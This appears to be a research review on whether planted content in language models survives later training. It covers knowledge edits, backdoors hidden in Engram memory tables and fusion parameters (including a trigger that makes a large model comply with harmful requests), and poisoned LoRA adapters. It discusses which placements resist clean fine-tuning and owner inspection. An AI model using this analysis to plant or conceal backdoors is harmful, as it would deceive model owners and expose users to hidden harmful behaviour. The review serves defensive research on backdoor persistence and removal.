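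The difference between the two methods also varies with the model. The clearest support comes from GPT2-XL, where full fine-tuning left MEMIT's edits unharmed but cut AlphaEdit's success from 93% to 25%. Under full fine-tuning, both methods kept their success in GPT-J and lost about three-quarters of it or more in Llama 2. With LoRA and 1,000 edits, the two methods lost similar shares in GPT-J and GPT2-XL, but in Llama 2 AlphaEdit lost 46% and MEMIT 9%.

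The null space can also fill up. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed the original results at 2,000 edits, but after 5,000 edits the success rate was 48% to 49% in all four models they tested. Their test measures whether the model prefers the new answer to the original one, so a model choosing at random would score about 50%. Suresh and Hariharan suggest the edits had saturated the null space. After 10,000 edits, however, the rate in GPT-J was back at 98%, and they could not tell whether the recovery was real.

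### Edited facts and facts learned in pretraining

*On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) compares 50 edited facts with 100 facts that GPT-2 XL had learned in pretraining. Wen and Zhang edited the model with ROME, MEMIT, ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer, and MALMEN, which trains a network to compute edits. They then fine-tuned it on web text, factual statements, film reviews or instructions. Before fine-tuning, they removed passages that shared important words with the tested facts. Editing alone cut recall of the pretrained facts from 100% to about 80%, where it stayed after fine-tuning. Edited facts generally survived fine-tuning less well, and a smaller test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave similar results.

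How well an edit lasted depended on how closely it matched the later data. ROME's and MEMIT's edits lasted worst under web text, film reviews and instructions, but ROME's lasted best under factual statements, which had the same format as the edits. MALMEN's edits lasted about as well as pretrained facts except under factual statements.

The edited answers had started with a probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for pretrained facts, so high initial confidence did not make a fact durable. Wen and Zhang suggest that pretrained facts last longer because the model learned them from many different phrasings and probably stores them across several layers.

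In one case, they changed the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from Microsoft to Apple. The model gave "Apple" a probability of 99.2% after the edit and 29.7% after less than half a pass through the web text. By 1.6 passes, Apple was no longer among the top three answers, but Microsoft had not returned, and the model's first choice was Intel. Cheng and colleagues also found that a model could lose a false edit without recovering the true fact. When an edit that moved a Frenchman's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia faded, the model answered "London".

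Freezing layers helped edits persist in Wen and Zhang's experiments. When they edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL and fine-tuned only the layers after the 40th of 48, edited facts lasted as well as pretrained ones. When they fine-tuned five layers at a time, edits to layer 10 faded most if those five were centred on it. They note that freezing restricts what the model can learn afterwards, slows training, and doesn't help once edits occupy every layer.

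Cheng and colleagues found less protection than Wen and Zhang did from leaving the edited layers out of training. They made AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 and then trained only the other layers. Edit success fell from 96% to 72% with 100 edits, and from 100% to 60% with 1,000. One possible reason is that they also trained layers before the edited ones, which could shift the keys that reach the edit. Wen and Zhang's best result came from freezing everything up to layer 40, which kept the keys reaching the edited layer unchanged.

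Cheng and colleagues also conclude that training only some layers removes more edits than training all of them, but this comparison looks unreliable. The all-layer results they give for Llama 2, 98% and 90.55%, match their results for GPT2-XL under DoRA. They separately report 61% and 57% for Llama 2 under DoRA, and using those figures would reduce or remove the advantage of training only some layers.

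### Edits that clean training left alone

Edits tied to a trigger can last much longer. In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) edited GPT2-XL and GPT-J to plant backdoors, then trained the models on clean task data or general instructions. The backdoors still worked on 82% to 100% of triggered inputs. Conventional backdoors in the same tests worked on only 0% to 51% after training, mostly below 20%, though some were weak from the start.

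The trigger was a rare string, which may explain part of the result because clean text would seldom have produced its key. The models and the form of the edit probably mattered too. MEMIT makes a similar kind of change, and in Cheng and colleagues' tests its edits also survived full fine-tuning in both models, even though they had no trigger. Cui and colleagues likewise found that BadEdit's success rate barely changed after clean training, though it had started at only about 50%.

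### Side memories and routers

Other editing methods leave the original weights alone and store edits in a separate memory, with a router that controls when it is used. In *Aging with GRACE*, Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) attach a list of entries to one layer of the model. Each entry has a key (the model's internal representation of the input that needed correcting), a trained value, and a radius. If a new input's representation falls within the radius of the nearest key, the value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise, the model runs as before. When two edits with different answers lie close together, GRACE shrinks their radii to half the distance between them so that their regions do not overlap.

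*WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) copies one layer's matrix W and writes all edits into the copy, W′. A router measures how differently the two matrices would respond to an input, ‖a(W′ − W)‖, where a is the layer's internal activation. If the difference exceeds the smallest value seen among the edits, the model uses the copy. WISE spreads groups of edits over random subsets of the copy's parameters and then merges them. In Llama 2, the router kept edits from changing answers to unrelated questions, but edits still damaged each other inside the copy, and the share that worked fell from 98% after one edit to 77% after 1,000.

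In *MEMOIR*, Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025) compared such methods over 15,000 successive edits to Llama 3. GRACE still gave the right answer for 99% of edited questions, MEMOIR for 87%, WISE for 43% and AlphaEdit for 2%. MEMOIR lets each edit change only some columns of an added matrix and records which ones. GRACE's reliability came with narrow coverage, since only 28% of rephrased questions got the edited answer. This would limit the damage from a false fact but matter less for a backdoor whose trigger always has the same wording. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) proposes the opposite approach, moving the keys for different wordings of a subject closer together so that an edit applies to more of them.

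These three studies measure survival under later edits, but none of them fine-tunes the whole model after editing, as an unsuspecting owner might. GRACE's keys are fixed, so fine-tuning the layers before them could move an input's representation out of range. With a radius of 3, an input at distance 1 from its key uses the edit, but if fine-tuning moves it to distance 3.5, the edit switches off completely. The MEMOIR paper says that its matching works because the earlier layers are frozen.

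With WISE, fine-tuning might even make a harmful edit affect more inputs. If training changed W but left W′ alone, the difference between the two matrices would grow for ordinary inputs too, and more of those inputs could cross the router's threshold and use the edited copy. This follows from the routing formula, but nobody appears to have tested it.

### Three meanings of isolation

The word "isolated" can describe a write that training doesn't update, one that ordinary inputs don't read, or one that points in an unused direction of shared weights. Only the first kind is protected by construction, because freezing its weights or masking their gradients keeps the stored numbers the same whatever the later data contain. Even this protects only the stored content, since LoRA fine-tuning suppressed edits without changing the weights that held them.

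A write that ordinary inputs don't read gets no gradient as long as later training data don't read it either. Even then, weight decay or a shifted query can weaken it. A write in an unused direction has the weakest protection because every input still passes through the same matrix. Editors choose the direction from a sample of old knowledge, and later training may go outside that sample.

A harmful write in a memory slot can fit either of the first two descriptions, depending on how the model's owner trains it. Under sparse memory finetuning, the mask protects unselected slots, and in Lin and colleagues' model the queries that find them can't change either. Under ordinary fine-tuning, a slot is protected only while clean inputs don't read it, and the weights around it change, as they did in the editing experiments. The losses seen in knowledge editing are therefore a better guide to ordinary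 fine-tuning than to continued sparse memory finetuning.

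## What has been tested in built-in memory tables?

Some recent models have a built-in memory table, and in 2026 researchers wrote harmful and harmless content into such tables. These experiments come closest to testing whether a rarely read slot preserves a harmful write, but none of the researchers then fine-tuned the model on ordinary clean data and measured how much of the written content remained.

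### How a gated memory table works

*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from DeepSeek and Peking University, introduced Engram. Engram finds its slots from the text alone, whereas a memory layer compares a learned query with learned keys. At each token, a fixed arithmetic function (a hash) turns the last two tokens into one row number and the last three into another. These short sequences are called n-grams. Several hash functions run side by side, each with its own table, and the module joins the rows they return into one list of numbers, e.

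The same words therefore fetch the same rows no matter how much the rest of the network has changed. Later training can't shift a query away from a harmful write, though it can in a memory layer. In this way a row resembles BERT's embedding for the rare string "cf", which kept its planted effect through clean fine-tuning.

A gate then scales what the table returned:

α = σ( RMSNorm(h) · RMSNorm(W_K e) / √d )

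Here h is the token's current internal representation, d is its length, W_K is a learned matrix, σ is the sigmoid function, which gives a number between 0 and 1, and RMSNorm rescales a list of numbers to a standard size. Another learned matrix, W_V, turns the rows into content, and a short convolution mixes in the results from a few earlier tokens:

v = α W_V e

output = SiLU(Conv(RMSNorm(v))) + v

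The module adds this output to h. The fusion parameters are the matrices, the convolution and the normalisation scales. All rows share them, and every token's lookup passes through them.

Under the gate formula, training in an earlier layer could nearly close the gate on an unchanged row by slightly changing the direction of h, leaving the row with little effect. After normalisation, and ignoring learned scales, the number inside σ is √d times the cosine of the angle between h and W_K e. Cheng and Tian's larger models have d = 2,560, so √d is about 51. A cosine of 0.05 then gives a gate of about 0.93, and a cosine of −0.05 gives about 0.07. Nobody has reported how much ordinary fine-tuning changes the direction of h.

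In one of Cheng and Tian's models, 5.7 billion of 26.7 billion parameters are in the table. When they switched off the table's output, the model kept only 29% of its original performance on TriviaQA but 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. Much of the model's factual knowledge evidently depends on the table, so a false fact may well be stored there too. A small share of n-grams accounts for most reads, so many rows are rarely read. They also trained the table without weight decay, so an unread row would not shrink as unread rows did in the OLMoE embedding table.

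*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a released model that uses this design. It has 125 billion parameters in its main network and another 51 billion in n-gram tables. The tables feed a single layer near the input, and the computer can hold them in ordinary memory instead of on its AI chips. Other researchers call this component a per-layer embedding.

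### A backdoor made of memory parameters

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BADENGRAM*, tested whether an attacker could build a backdoor into a finished model by changing only its memory component. The attacker obtains a released model, alters the table, the fusion parameters or both, and passes on the modified model. The rest of the network stays frozen.

The first model was small, with 14.2 million parameters and four layers, each with an Engram module. It sorted 64-token sequences into five classes. The backdoor made it choose the attacker's class whenever a short fixed trigger appeared. The trigger's tokens never occurred in the ordinary data. Unless stated otherwise, the attack changed only the 72 rows that the trigger's own n-grams pointed to. The figures below are averages over three runs, except those for the rows-only attack.

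| Parameters changed | Attack success | Attacker's class chosen without the trigger | Accuracy on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion parameters and 72 rows | 96.6% | 0.1% | 99.6% |
| Fusion parameters only | 90.3% | 0.4% | 98.5% |
| 72 rows only (one run) | 30.5% | 0% | 99.95% |
| Fusion parameters and about 39,000 rows | 95.9% | 0.4% | 89.3% |

The rows-only attack is the closest to a write in a rarely read slot, and it was the weakest attack. Fogel and colleagues describe it as exploratory because they ran it once, and it fell short of the 80% success they required of a working attack. The result shows that rows can hold part of a backdoor without help from shared weights, but not how much they can hold. A write that works on 30% of triggered inputs would also be a poor starting point for measuring persistence.

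Fogel and colleagues then tested the strongest version of the backdoor, which combined both kinds of change, by intervening on one step of the lookup at a time while leaving the trigger in the input. Closing the gates over the trigger cut the attack's success rate from 96.6% to 0.32%, and restoring the clean values of the retrieved rows cut it to 0.15%. The backdoor therefore worked through the memory component, and the trigger's presence elsewhere in the network was not enough to activate it.

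Another test combined gates and content from the clean and attacked models. The attack still succeeded 95.1% of the time with clean gates and attacked content, but only 8.9% of the time with attacked gates and clean content. In the clean model, the gate was already about half open on the trigger. Training the backdoor opened it further in one run and closed it somewhat in the other two. Most of the harmful content reached the output through W_V, which all rows share.

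The most useful result for persistence comes from mixing parts of the clean and attacked models. Attacked rows with clean fusion parameters gave 0.85% attack success, and clean rows with attacked fusion parameters gave 0.10%. The two parts had adapted to each other during training. If later training returned the fusion parameters to their old values, the backdoor would be gone even if the 72 rows never changed. But clean training would rarely restore those parameters fully, and the experiment didn't include partial restoration.

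### The attack on a 176-billion-parameter model

Fogel and colleagues repeated the attack on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. They changed only the fusion parameters (32.8 million, or 0.019% of the model) and left the table unchanged. The backdoor was meant to make the model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse. They trained one version of the model on each of two standard sets of such requests and tested on requests held out from training.

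| Condition | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Clean model, trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Backdoored model, trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

These percentages exclude answers that agreed to the request but contained nothing harmful. A second, unrelated trigger reached 67.0% on HarmBench. On 100 ordinary factual questions without the trigger, the AdvBench version answered 84 correctly and the clean model 87, a difference that could be due to chance. An owner who checked only the table would find no changes.

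The paper calls the backdoor persistent in the sense that it survives saving and reloading the model. The small model's outputs were identical before and after reloading. For Qwen, the evidence is that the saved model still showed the behaviour. Neither test involved further training, so neither measures persistence under benign fine-tuning.

We also can't learn much about rarely read slots from the Qwen result, because the attack changed none of them. It changed fusion parameters that process every token of every input. If the owner trains these parameters, a clean batch can produce gradients for them at every step, so whether the backdoor lasts should depend on strength and gradient compatibility, as it did for the ordinary backdoors of Zhan and colleagues. An owner who froze the memory component, or trained only an adapter elsewhere, would leave the altered parameters in place, however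 often the model used them.

### Rare triggers, common rows

Fogel and colleagues found that clean inputs still read the 72 rows, so the rows are not fully isolated even though the trigger never appears in clean data. In a probe of 20,000 clean examples, 42.0% read at least one of the 72, with an average of 0.55 reads per example. When the attack could change about 39,000 rows, every clean example read some of them, with an average of about 303 reads per example.

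Since the trigger's tokens are absent from clean data, these reads must be hash collisions, where two different n-grams map to the same row. The small model has 16 tables (two n-gram lengths and two hash functions in each of four layers) of 8,191 rows, or about 131,000 rows. A 64-token example makes about 1,000 lookups. If those lookups fell at random, the 72 rows would receive 1,000 × 72 / 131,000 ≈ 0.55 reads per example, and 1 − e^(−0.55), or 42%, of examples would read at least one of them. Both figures match the probe, so choosing a rare trigger did not make these rows less likely to be read than rows picked at random.

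Clean training would therefore reach these rows quickly. By the same arithmetic, a batch of 32 examples would have about a 22% chance of reading any given one of the 72 rows. The chance that 50 batches in a row all missed it would be about five in a million.

The backdoored model still kept 99.6% accuracy on ordinary inputs and almost never chose the attacker's class without the trigger. A clean n-gram that collides with an attacked row under one hash function will usually land on clean rows under the others, so it picks up only a fragment of the harmful content. Clean inputs can therefore read attacked rows with little effect on the output. An owner who sees no damage on clean tests can't infer that clean training would leave those rows unchanged. It is unknown how quickly that training would erase the harmful content, because clean inputs that the model already handles well produce only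 small gradients.

Real tables are far larger, which should make collisions rarer. Hashing also changes the earlier exposure model. An n-gram always lands on the same row, so repeating text reaches no new rows. Exposure depends on D, the number of different n-grams of a given length in the later data, and M, the number of rows in the hash table. The chance that none of these n-grams lands on a particular row is about e^(−D/M).

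Cheng and Tian tested tables with between 258,000 and 10 million slots. If the later data contained one million different three-token sequences and each hash table had 10 million rows, about 90% of the rows holding a harmful write would escape collisions, however many passes the training made. With 258,000 rows, about 2% would escape, and with the 8,191 rows of the small model, practically none. This estimate covers only accidental collisions. If the later text contains the same n-grams as the write, the model will read those rows regardless of the table's size.

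This makes table size important, but developers may not keep enlarging the table. The Qwen Team found that a larger n-gram vocabulary kept lowering training loss while benchmark accuracy levelled off. A developer who stopped at that point might leave a table where collisions still matter.

### Five thousand edits in a row

The best evidence on whether writes persist in a memory table comes from knowledge editing. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) edited facts in LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in n-gram tables. This model has no gate and averages the table's output with the token's own embedding.

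For each fact, their method first finds a change to the memory output that makes the model give the new answer. It looks for one change that works for the original prompt and for four rephrasings that the model generates itself. It then divides that change among the n-grams that end at the last token of the subject's name. Many prompts can share an n-gram, so it solves for all the updates in a batch together, by minimising

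‖AU − B‖² + Σⱼ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

A records which prompts use which n-grams, U holds the updates uⱼ, and B holds the changes needed for each prompt. The penalty λⱼ is larger for n-grams that are short or common in Wikipedia.

The penalty pushes content towards rarely read entries, much as the TF-IDF rule does in sparse memory finetuning. For a prompt whose n-grams of two, three and four tokens don't occur in the Wikipedia sample, the paper's settings give penalties of 0.41, 0.11 and 0.06. The formula then assigns these n-grams about 8%, 31% and 57% of the required change, so most of the write goes to the four-token sequence, which other text is least likely to contain.

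Cai and colleagues made 5,000 successive edits in batches of 100 and retested all the earlier ones as they went. One of their two datasets, CounterFact, consists of deliberately false statements, so it in effect tests whether false writes survive later false writes. An edit succeeded if the model preferred the new answer to the old one, and at the end only 49 of the 5,000 edits failed on their original prompts.

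Most failures occurred where edits overlapped. Of the 5,000 facts, 433 shared at least one selected n-gram with another fact, and these accounted for 48 of the 49 failures. Their success rate was about 89%. Only one of the other 4,567 facts failed, so entries that no other edit selected kept their content almost perfectly in this experiment. The paper groups the final results by sharing and not by age, so we can't tell whether the 48 worked at first and were lost later or never worked.

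Each edited fact depended largely on a few updates. In a test after 2,000 edits, Cai and colleagues switched off the updates for the fact being tested, fewer than five on average. Of the 5,850 prompts that had produced the new answer, 5,228 stopped doing so. When they switched off the same number of unrelated updates, all the prompts still produced the new answer.

Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about ordinary tables. Cai and colleagues kept each update in a store separate from the hashed tables and indexed it by its exact token sequence, so two n-grams could never collide and later edits could overlap with earlier ones only through a shared sequence. Every later write also came from the same method, which, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, computes its targets from the already edited model and avoids common n-grams.

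One of their comparison methods did write into the real hashed tables, using gradient descent to train every row that the edit prompts read. After 2,000 false edits, 93.9% still worked on their original prompts, but only 40.7% worked on rephrased ones, and the model's accuracy on unrelated facts fell from 86.8% to 66.6%. A similar method that used the exact store and trained only the n-grams at the subject's name scored 99.0%, 59.1% and 85.2% on the same three measures. The methods differ in which positions they train as well as in where they store the result, so the gap can't be attributed to collisions alone. Still, most of the false facts survived on their original prompts, in rows that later edits also used.

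In *Delta N-gram*, by contrast, most facts were lost after a second write to a gated table. The two studies differ in their models, training and tests of success, and together their results suggest that survival depends heavily on how later writes are made.

### Personal facts stored as rows

In *User as Engram*, Li (2026) used a table to store facts about individual users, such as the name of someone's doctor. DeepSeek had released code for Engram but no trained model, so Li trained four small ones, with 178 million to 1.22 billion parameters. Each fact is stored in about 16 rows, selected by the words leading up to the answer.

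For 16 test facts, Li compared the model's internal representations before and after each write. The change was exactly zero at every position that didn't complete the trigger phrase. Where the phrase was completed, the gate opened from 0.02 to 0.99. The same row feeds both the key and the content, so a write can open its own gate without any change to the shared weights. This suggests that rows alone can hold a working response, at least a short answer, despite the weak rows-only result in BADENGRAM.

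Facts interfered when many were active at once. When each fact had private rows, the model's first choice was correct for at least 98% of facts, even with 1,000 of them. When all 1,000 were in one user's table, accuracy fell to about 35% in a 339-million-parameter model and 28% in the largest one. Li attributes the drop to rows that the model reads in the same pass and that training must adjust together. When two sets of facts used the same trigger words, their addresses collided and the later write replaced the earlier one.

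The last case shows how a later write can remove a harmful one. A correction with the same wording would select the same rows and replace the false answer. It would miss a false answer stored under different wording, because different words select different rows.

Recall also depended on the table's position in the network. Li's main tests wrote to a table in a later layer. When Li wrote the same facts into an early table with equal effort, recall dropped from perfect to about a quarter. The layers above an early table have more opportunity to rework what it adds. Qwen's table is near the input, so clean training could alter many later layers that a write there depends on, although the write's address would stay fixed.

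Li's system stores each user's rows outside the model. For each request, it copies them into the shared table, runs the model, and then restores the original rows. Different users' writes are therefore never in the table together, and the table is not trained in between. The facts remain available, but this does not show whether they would survive clean training. If the owner updated the fusion parameters, the saved rows would pass through matrices they were not fitted to. In the BADENGRAM recombination test, that mismatch was enough to remove the behaviour.

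### The experiment still missing

A direct test would plant the same harmful response in several versions of one model, storing it only in rows, only in fusion parameters, or only in the main network. The response would need similar success rates and strength in every version at the start, because strength also affects persistence. For the rows-only versions, the experimenters would choose rows that the model reads at very different rates on clean text. They would measure those rates from the actual addresses, because a rare trigger can still use a frequently read row.

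They would then train every version on clean data, once with all parameters trainable and once with the table frozen, and test the response at intervals. They would also need to vary the table size and train with and without weight decay. During training, they would count the updates to each row and record the gate's value on triggered inputs. When a response faded, they could restore the original rows or the original fusion parameters, one at a time, to find out which change had caused this.

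If isolation protects harmful writes, then among writes of equal strength, persistence should rise steadily as their rows are read less often. If harmful writes fade just as fast in rows that clean text never reads as in commonly read ones, the loss must come from the shared parameters, and isolating the stored content matters less than it appears. Li released all four small models and the code, so a first version of the test would not need a model the size of Qwen's.

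## What happens to harmful learning kept in a separate adapter?

A harmful write in a gated memory table may depend on the shared fusion parameters, but an adapter can store the whole write by itself. A LoRA adapter changes a layer's output from Wh to (W + BA)h, where h is the layer's input, W is the original weight matrix, and A and B are thin matrices the developer trained. Once the developer freezes A and B, the harmful weights don't change while the adapter is loaded.

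A harmful response learned in a separate adapter is less likely to persist than the adapter's weights, because it also depends on whether the model uses the adapter for a given input, what other adapters add to the same layers, and the base model. Developers who teach a model a series of tasks with adapters can freeze one adapter per task and let a router choose among them, keep all the adapters active at once, or merge each adapter into the model's weights before training the next.

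### One frozen adapter per task

*Latent-LoRA* (Rahimi Azghan, Gudur and colleagues, 2026) freezes each task's adapter after training and uses a router that needs no gradient training. For each task, it averages the token embeddings of each training text and fits a statistical model to those averages. Given a new input x, the router compares x's average embedding with each task's model to calculate the probability p(t | x) that x belongs to task t. The language model then blends the adapters, weighting each by its task's probability.

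With this design, performance on an old task can change only if the router gives weight to the wrong adapter or the blended adapters interfere. On a sequence of 15 language tasks, final scores averaged 0.01 points below each task's best score. When Rahimi Azghan and colleagues removed the router and added all the adapters together, the average drop in one task order was 12.9 points. Most of the protection therefore came from not applying other adapters to the input.

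The experiments included no harmful content, but the routing formula allows some inferences. A 5-token trigger in a 200-token prompt contributes only 2.5% of the average embedding, so the rest of the prompt would mostly determine which adapter the model uses. A backdoor in an adapter for summarising news would therefore seldom work on a medical question, even with the trigger present. Adding tasks could also weaken the backdoor, even if nobody changes the adapter. If the harmful adapter has a weight of 0.98 on its usual inputs, and the developer adds a task with very similar texts that fits those inputs equally well, the weight drops to about 0.49.

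### All adapters active at once

O-LoRA, a method from 2023, has no router. It freezes each adapter after training and applies all of them to every input:

output = (W + Σₜ BₜAₜ)h

To limit interference, it adds a penalty when training adapter k:

loss = loss on the new data + λ Σᵢ ‖AᵢAₖᵀ‖²

The sum runs over the earlier adapters i, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The penalty is zero when every row of the new A is at right angles to every row of the earlier ones. The new adapter then adds nothing to the output for an input that lies entirely in the span of an old adapter's rows.

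Real inputs rarely align with a single adapter's direction. For example, a layer with two inputs and one output might have a harmful adapter with A = (1, 0) and B = 5, and a later adapter with A = (0, 1) and B = −5. The two A vectors are orthogonal, so the orthogonality penalty is zero. On the input (1, 0), the harmful adapter adds 5 and the later one adds nothing. On the input (0.6, 0.8), the harmful adapter adds 3 and the later one adds −4, for a total of −1. Orthogonality and freezing therefore don't guarantee that the harmful response will appear.

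### Twenty facts in a row

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 invented facts into a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Most, such as a metal melting when cooled, contradicted common knowledge. They trained a new LoRA adapter for each fact and merged it into the weights before starting on the next.

The researchers compared several ways of writing a fact. One repeated the same statement in two fixed formats. Another used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. They also tried distillation, in which a copy of the model with the fact in its prompt teaches the model to answer when the fact is not in the prompt. After the twentieth write, they tested the first 19 facts with questions not used in training.

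| How every fact was written | Correct answers about the first 19 facts |
|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 1% |
| Distillation on answers the teacher wrote | 13% |
| Distillation on the model's own answers (two versions) | 27% and 31% |
| Varied examples | 46% |

How well the model retained a fact depended more on how later facts were written than on how that fact was written. In a separate test, O'Neill and colleagues wrote one fact and then ten others, varying the method for each part independently. When the later facts were repeated statements, the model answered 8% to 9% of questions about the first fact correctly, regardless of how the first fact was written. When the later facts were varied examples, it answered 44% to 48% correctly. An attacker who controls only the harmful write might therefore have little influence over how long it lasts under this kind of training. However, repeated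 statements also changed the weights more, and the experiment did not control for this difference.

Much of the forgotten material was still detectable. In 54 cases, the model failed every question about a fact written as a repeated statement, but the statement's log-probability kept a median of 69% of its gain from the original write. About 69% of the wrong answers in these cases contained content from a fact written later, so newer writes had often displaced the old answer without fully erasing it. A harmful fact could also remain in the weights after the model stopped repeating it, though O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the forgotten answers were recoverable.

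They then kept the adapters separate, frozen and all active, and tested whether O-LoRA's penalty helped. On questions that required applying a fact or combining it with other knowledge, the model answered 44.4% correctly without the penalty and 46.7% with it, compared with 45.6% for merged adapters. The penalty reduced the overlap between adapters from 0.0076 to 0.0029 on a scale from 0 to 1, but there was little overlap to remove. Freezing the old adapters preserved no more than merging them did, presumably because every later adapter still acted on the questions about old facts.

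Orthogonality mattered more in *Latent-LoRA*. With the router removed, a similar penalty cut the average drop in scores from 30.1 to 12.9 points. All its adapters work within the same small set of directions in each weight matrix, so they probably overlapped much more from the start.

Over longer sequences, merging preserves little unless it is combined with other methods. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization*, taught models 100 sets of questions and answers in turn. Plain sequential fine-tuning retained 1.2% of the answers, and the best single protective method retained 8.1%. Combining adapter merging with generated replay, self-distillation and a penalty on changes to important weights retained 34.9%. A copy of the model made before each task generated the replay texts, so they could include a false statement that the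 model produced unprompted, but would seldom include a rare trigger.

### How little poison an adapter needs

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to detect prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text to hijack a model. Lelle poisoned the training data with malicious prompts that were labeled "benign" and preceded by a trigger, a citation of a particular internet standard (RFC). With 25 poisoned examples added to 546 clean ones, the adapter classified every triggered attack in the test as benign, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95%. With 10 poisoned examples, the backdoor hardly worked. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model needed fewer, as 5 examples produced 58% attack success and 15 produced near-complete success.

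How well an adapter learned the backdoor also depended on its rank, the number of rows in A, which limits how complex a change the adapter can make. At 25 poisoned examples, adapters of rank 16 and 32 learned the backdoor fully, while those of rank 8 averaged 53%. All of them performed the ordinary task about equally well.

The backdoors also responded to inputs absent from the poisoned data. With 50 poisoned examples, other RFC citations set off the Qwen backdoor 96% of the time, but similarly worded citations of other technical authorities set it off only 17% of the time. The same poison in a small Llama model produced a backdoor that responded to almost any prefix starting with "per", the first word of the trigger. A longer trigger made of more common words produced a weaker backdoor that responded only to close variants of the phrase.

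This affects persistence because it determines which clean texts can counteract the backdoor. If later training included correctly labelled prompts that cite other RFCs, those examples would work directly against the Qwen backdoor. Lelle did not train the poisoned adapters further or combine them with others, so this is an inference.

### Combining and retraining poisoned adapters

In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of combining a poisoned adapter with a clean one. Their backdoor made Llama-2-7B mention Amazon when asked about OpenAI. They put the backdoor in one adapter for mathematics and another for programming, and also moved each poisoned adapter to Llama-2-chat, a version of the base model further trained for conversation and safety.

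| Poisoned adapter | Attack success alone | Combined with a clean adapter | Moved to Llama-2-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 92.5% | 80% | 60% |
| Programming | 85% | 55% | 15% |

Combining the adapters left a persistence of 86% for the mathematics backdoor and 65% for the programming one. These figures are rough, since every rate is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 test questions. The way Liu and colleagues combined the adapters may also have contributed to the loss. They added the corresponding thin matrices before multiplying them, which creates cross terms (products of one adapter's A and the other's B) that neither adapter was trained with. Adding the finished products, as O-LoRA does, avoids these terms.

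Developers often reduce the strength of adapters when they combine them. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) merged four public adapters into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The merge cut accuracy on math word problems from 70.7% to 60.3% at full strength, but only to 70.5% at half strength, so a developer would have good reason to choose half strength.

Halving a poisoned adapter would not necessarily halve its attack success rate. Suppose the correct token leads the planted one by 3 points of raw score without the adapter, and the planted token leads by 5 with it, a shift of 8 points. If half the adapter shifts the scores by 4, the planted token still leads by 1 and the model still gives the harmful response. If the correct token had started 6 points ahead and the planted token still led by 5 with the full adapter, half the adapter would shift the scores by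 5.5, and the backdoor would fail. Aharon and colleagues merged no backdoored adapters, so we don't know which case is more typical.

In one study, retraining poisoned adapters on clean data barely changed how often their backdoors worked. Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LoRA-Patch*, poisoned adapters for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with five kinds of backdoor, each of which made the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They then fine-tuned each adapter on clean data as a baseline for their own defence, which steers the model's internal activations. Average attack success went from 76.8% to 78.4% in one model, 73.7% to 72.7% in another, and 78.2% to 78.6% in the third.

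This was a light test. Huo and colleagues report timings for one model, on which the fine-tuning took 49 seconds, whereas Zhan and colleagues ran 3,000 clean updates and removed most of their ordinary backdoors. The adapters had also already learned the mathematics task, so more clean mathematics probably produced small gradients. The result shows that a brief clean-up can leave a poisoned adapter almost unchanged, but it doesn't show that the backdoor would survive long training on new material.

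### When the base model changes

A developer may replace or update the base model and keep the old adapter. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, then continued pretraining the base on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news in turn. After each stage they attached the unchanged adapter and tested general knowledge. Scores were always lower than with the original base but higher than with no adapter. The highest of the four scores came after the last stage, so the damage depended on the kind of base training as well as the amount.

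The test involved no harmful content, but a harmful write would probably weaken in a similar way, as the transfers to Llama-2-chat also suggest. The repair proposed by Xu and colleagues could restore the harmful write. They build a new adapter from a weighted mix of the old adapter and the change in the base, then fine-tune it. In two preliminary tests, the best weight for the old adapter was 1.8 or 1.9. If the old adapter held a backdoor, the new one would start with a copy at nearly twice the strength.

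A bigger change to the base model can prevent direct reuse of an adapter. *Heirloom* (2026) describes a phone model whose successor has fewer layers, different attention projections and a larger vocabulary with different token IDs. It proposes training a new adapter to learn from the old personalised model. This could copy harmful behaviour that appears on ordinary inputs, but would probably miss a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the training texts.

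### Preservation and removal

Of the three arrangements, using one frozen adapter per task with a reliable router should best preserve a harmful write. Later training can't change the harmful adapter's weights, and other adapters have little effect on the inputs it serves. Keeping all adapters active preserves the weights equally well, but later adapters can outweigh them. Merging gives the weakest guarantee because later updates act on the same matrix, although in O'Neill and colleagues' experiment, merging retained as much as keeping the adapters separate.

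Routing also makes removal simplest. The developer can delete the harmful adapter and its router entry without changing the other adapters. Inputs that used to reach the deleted adapter would go to the others, which may handle them badly. With O-LoRA, the deletion itself is just as easy, but each later adapter was trained with the harmful one active and may depend on it.

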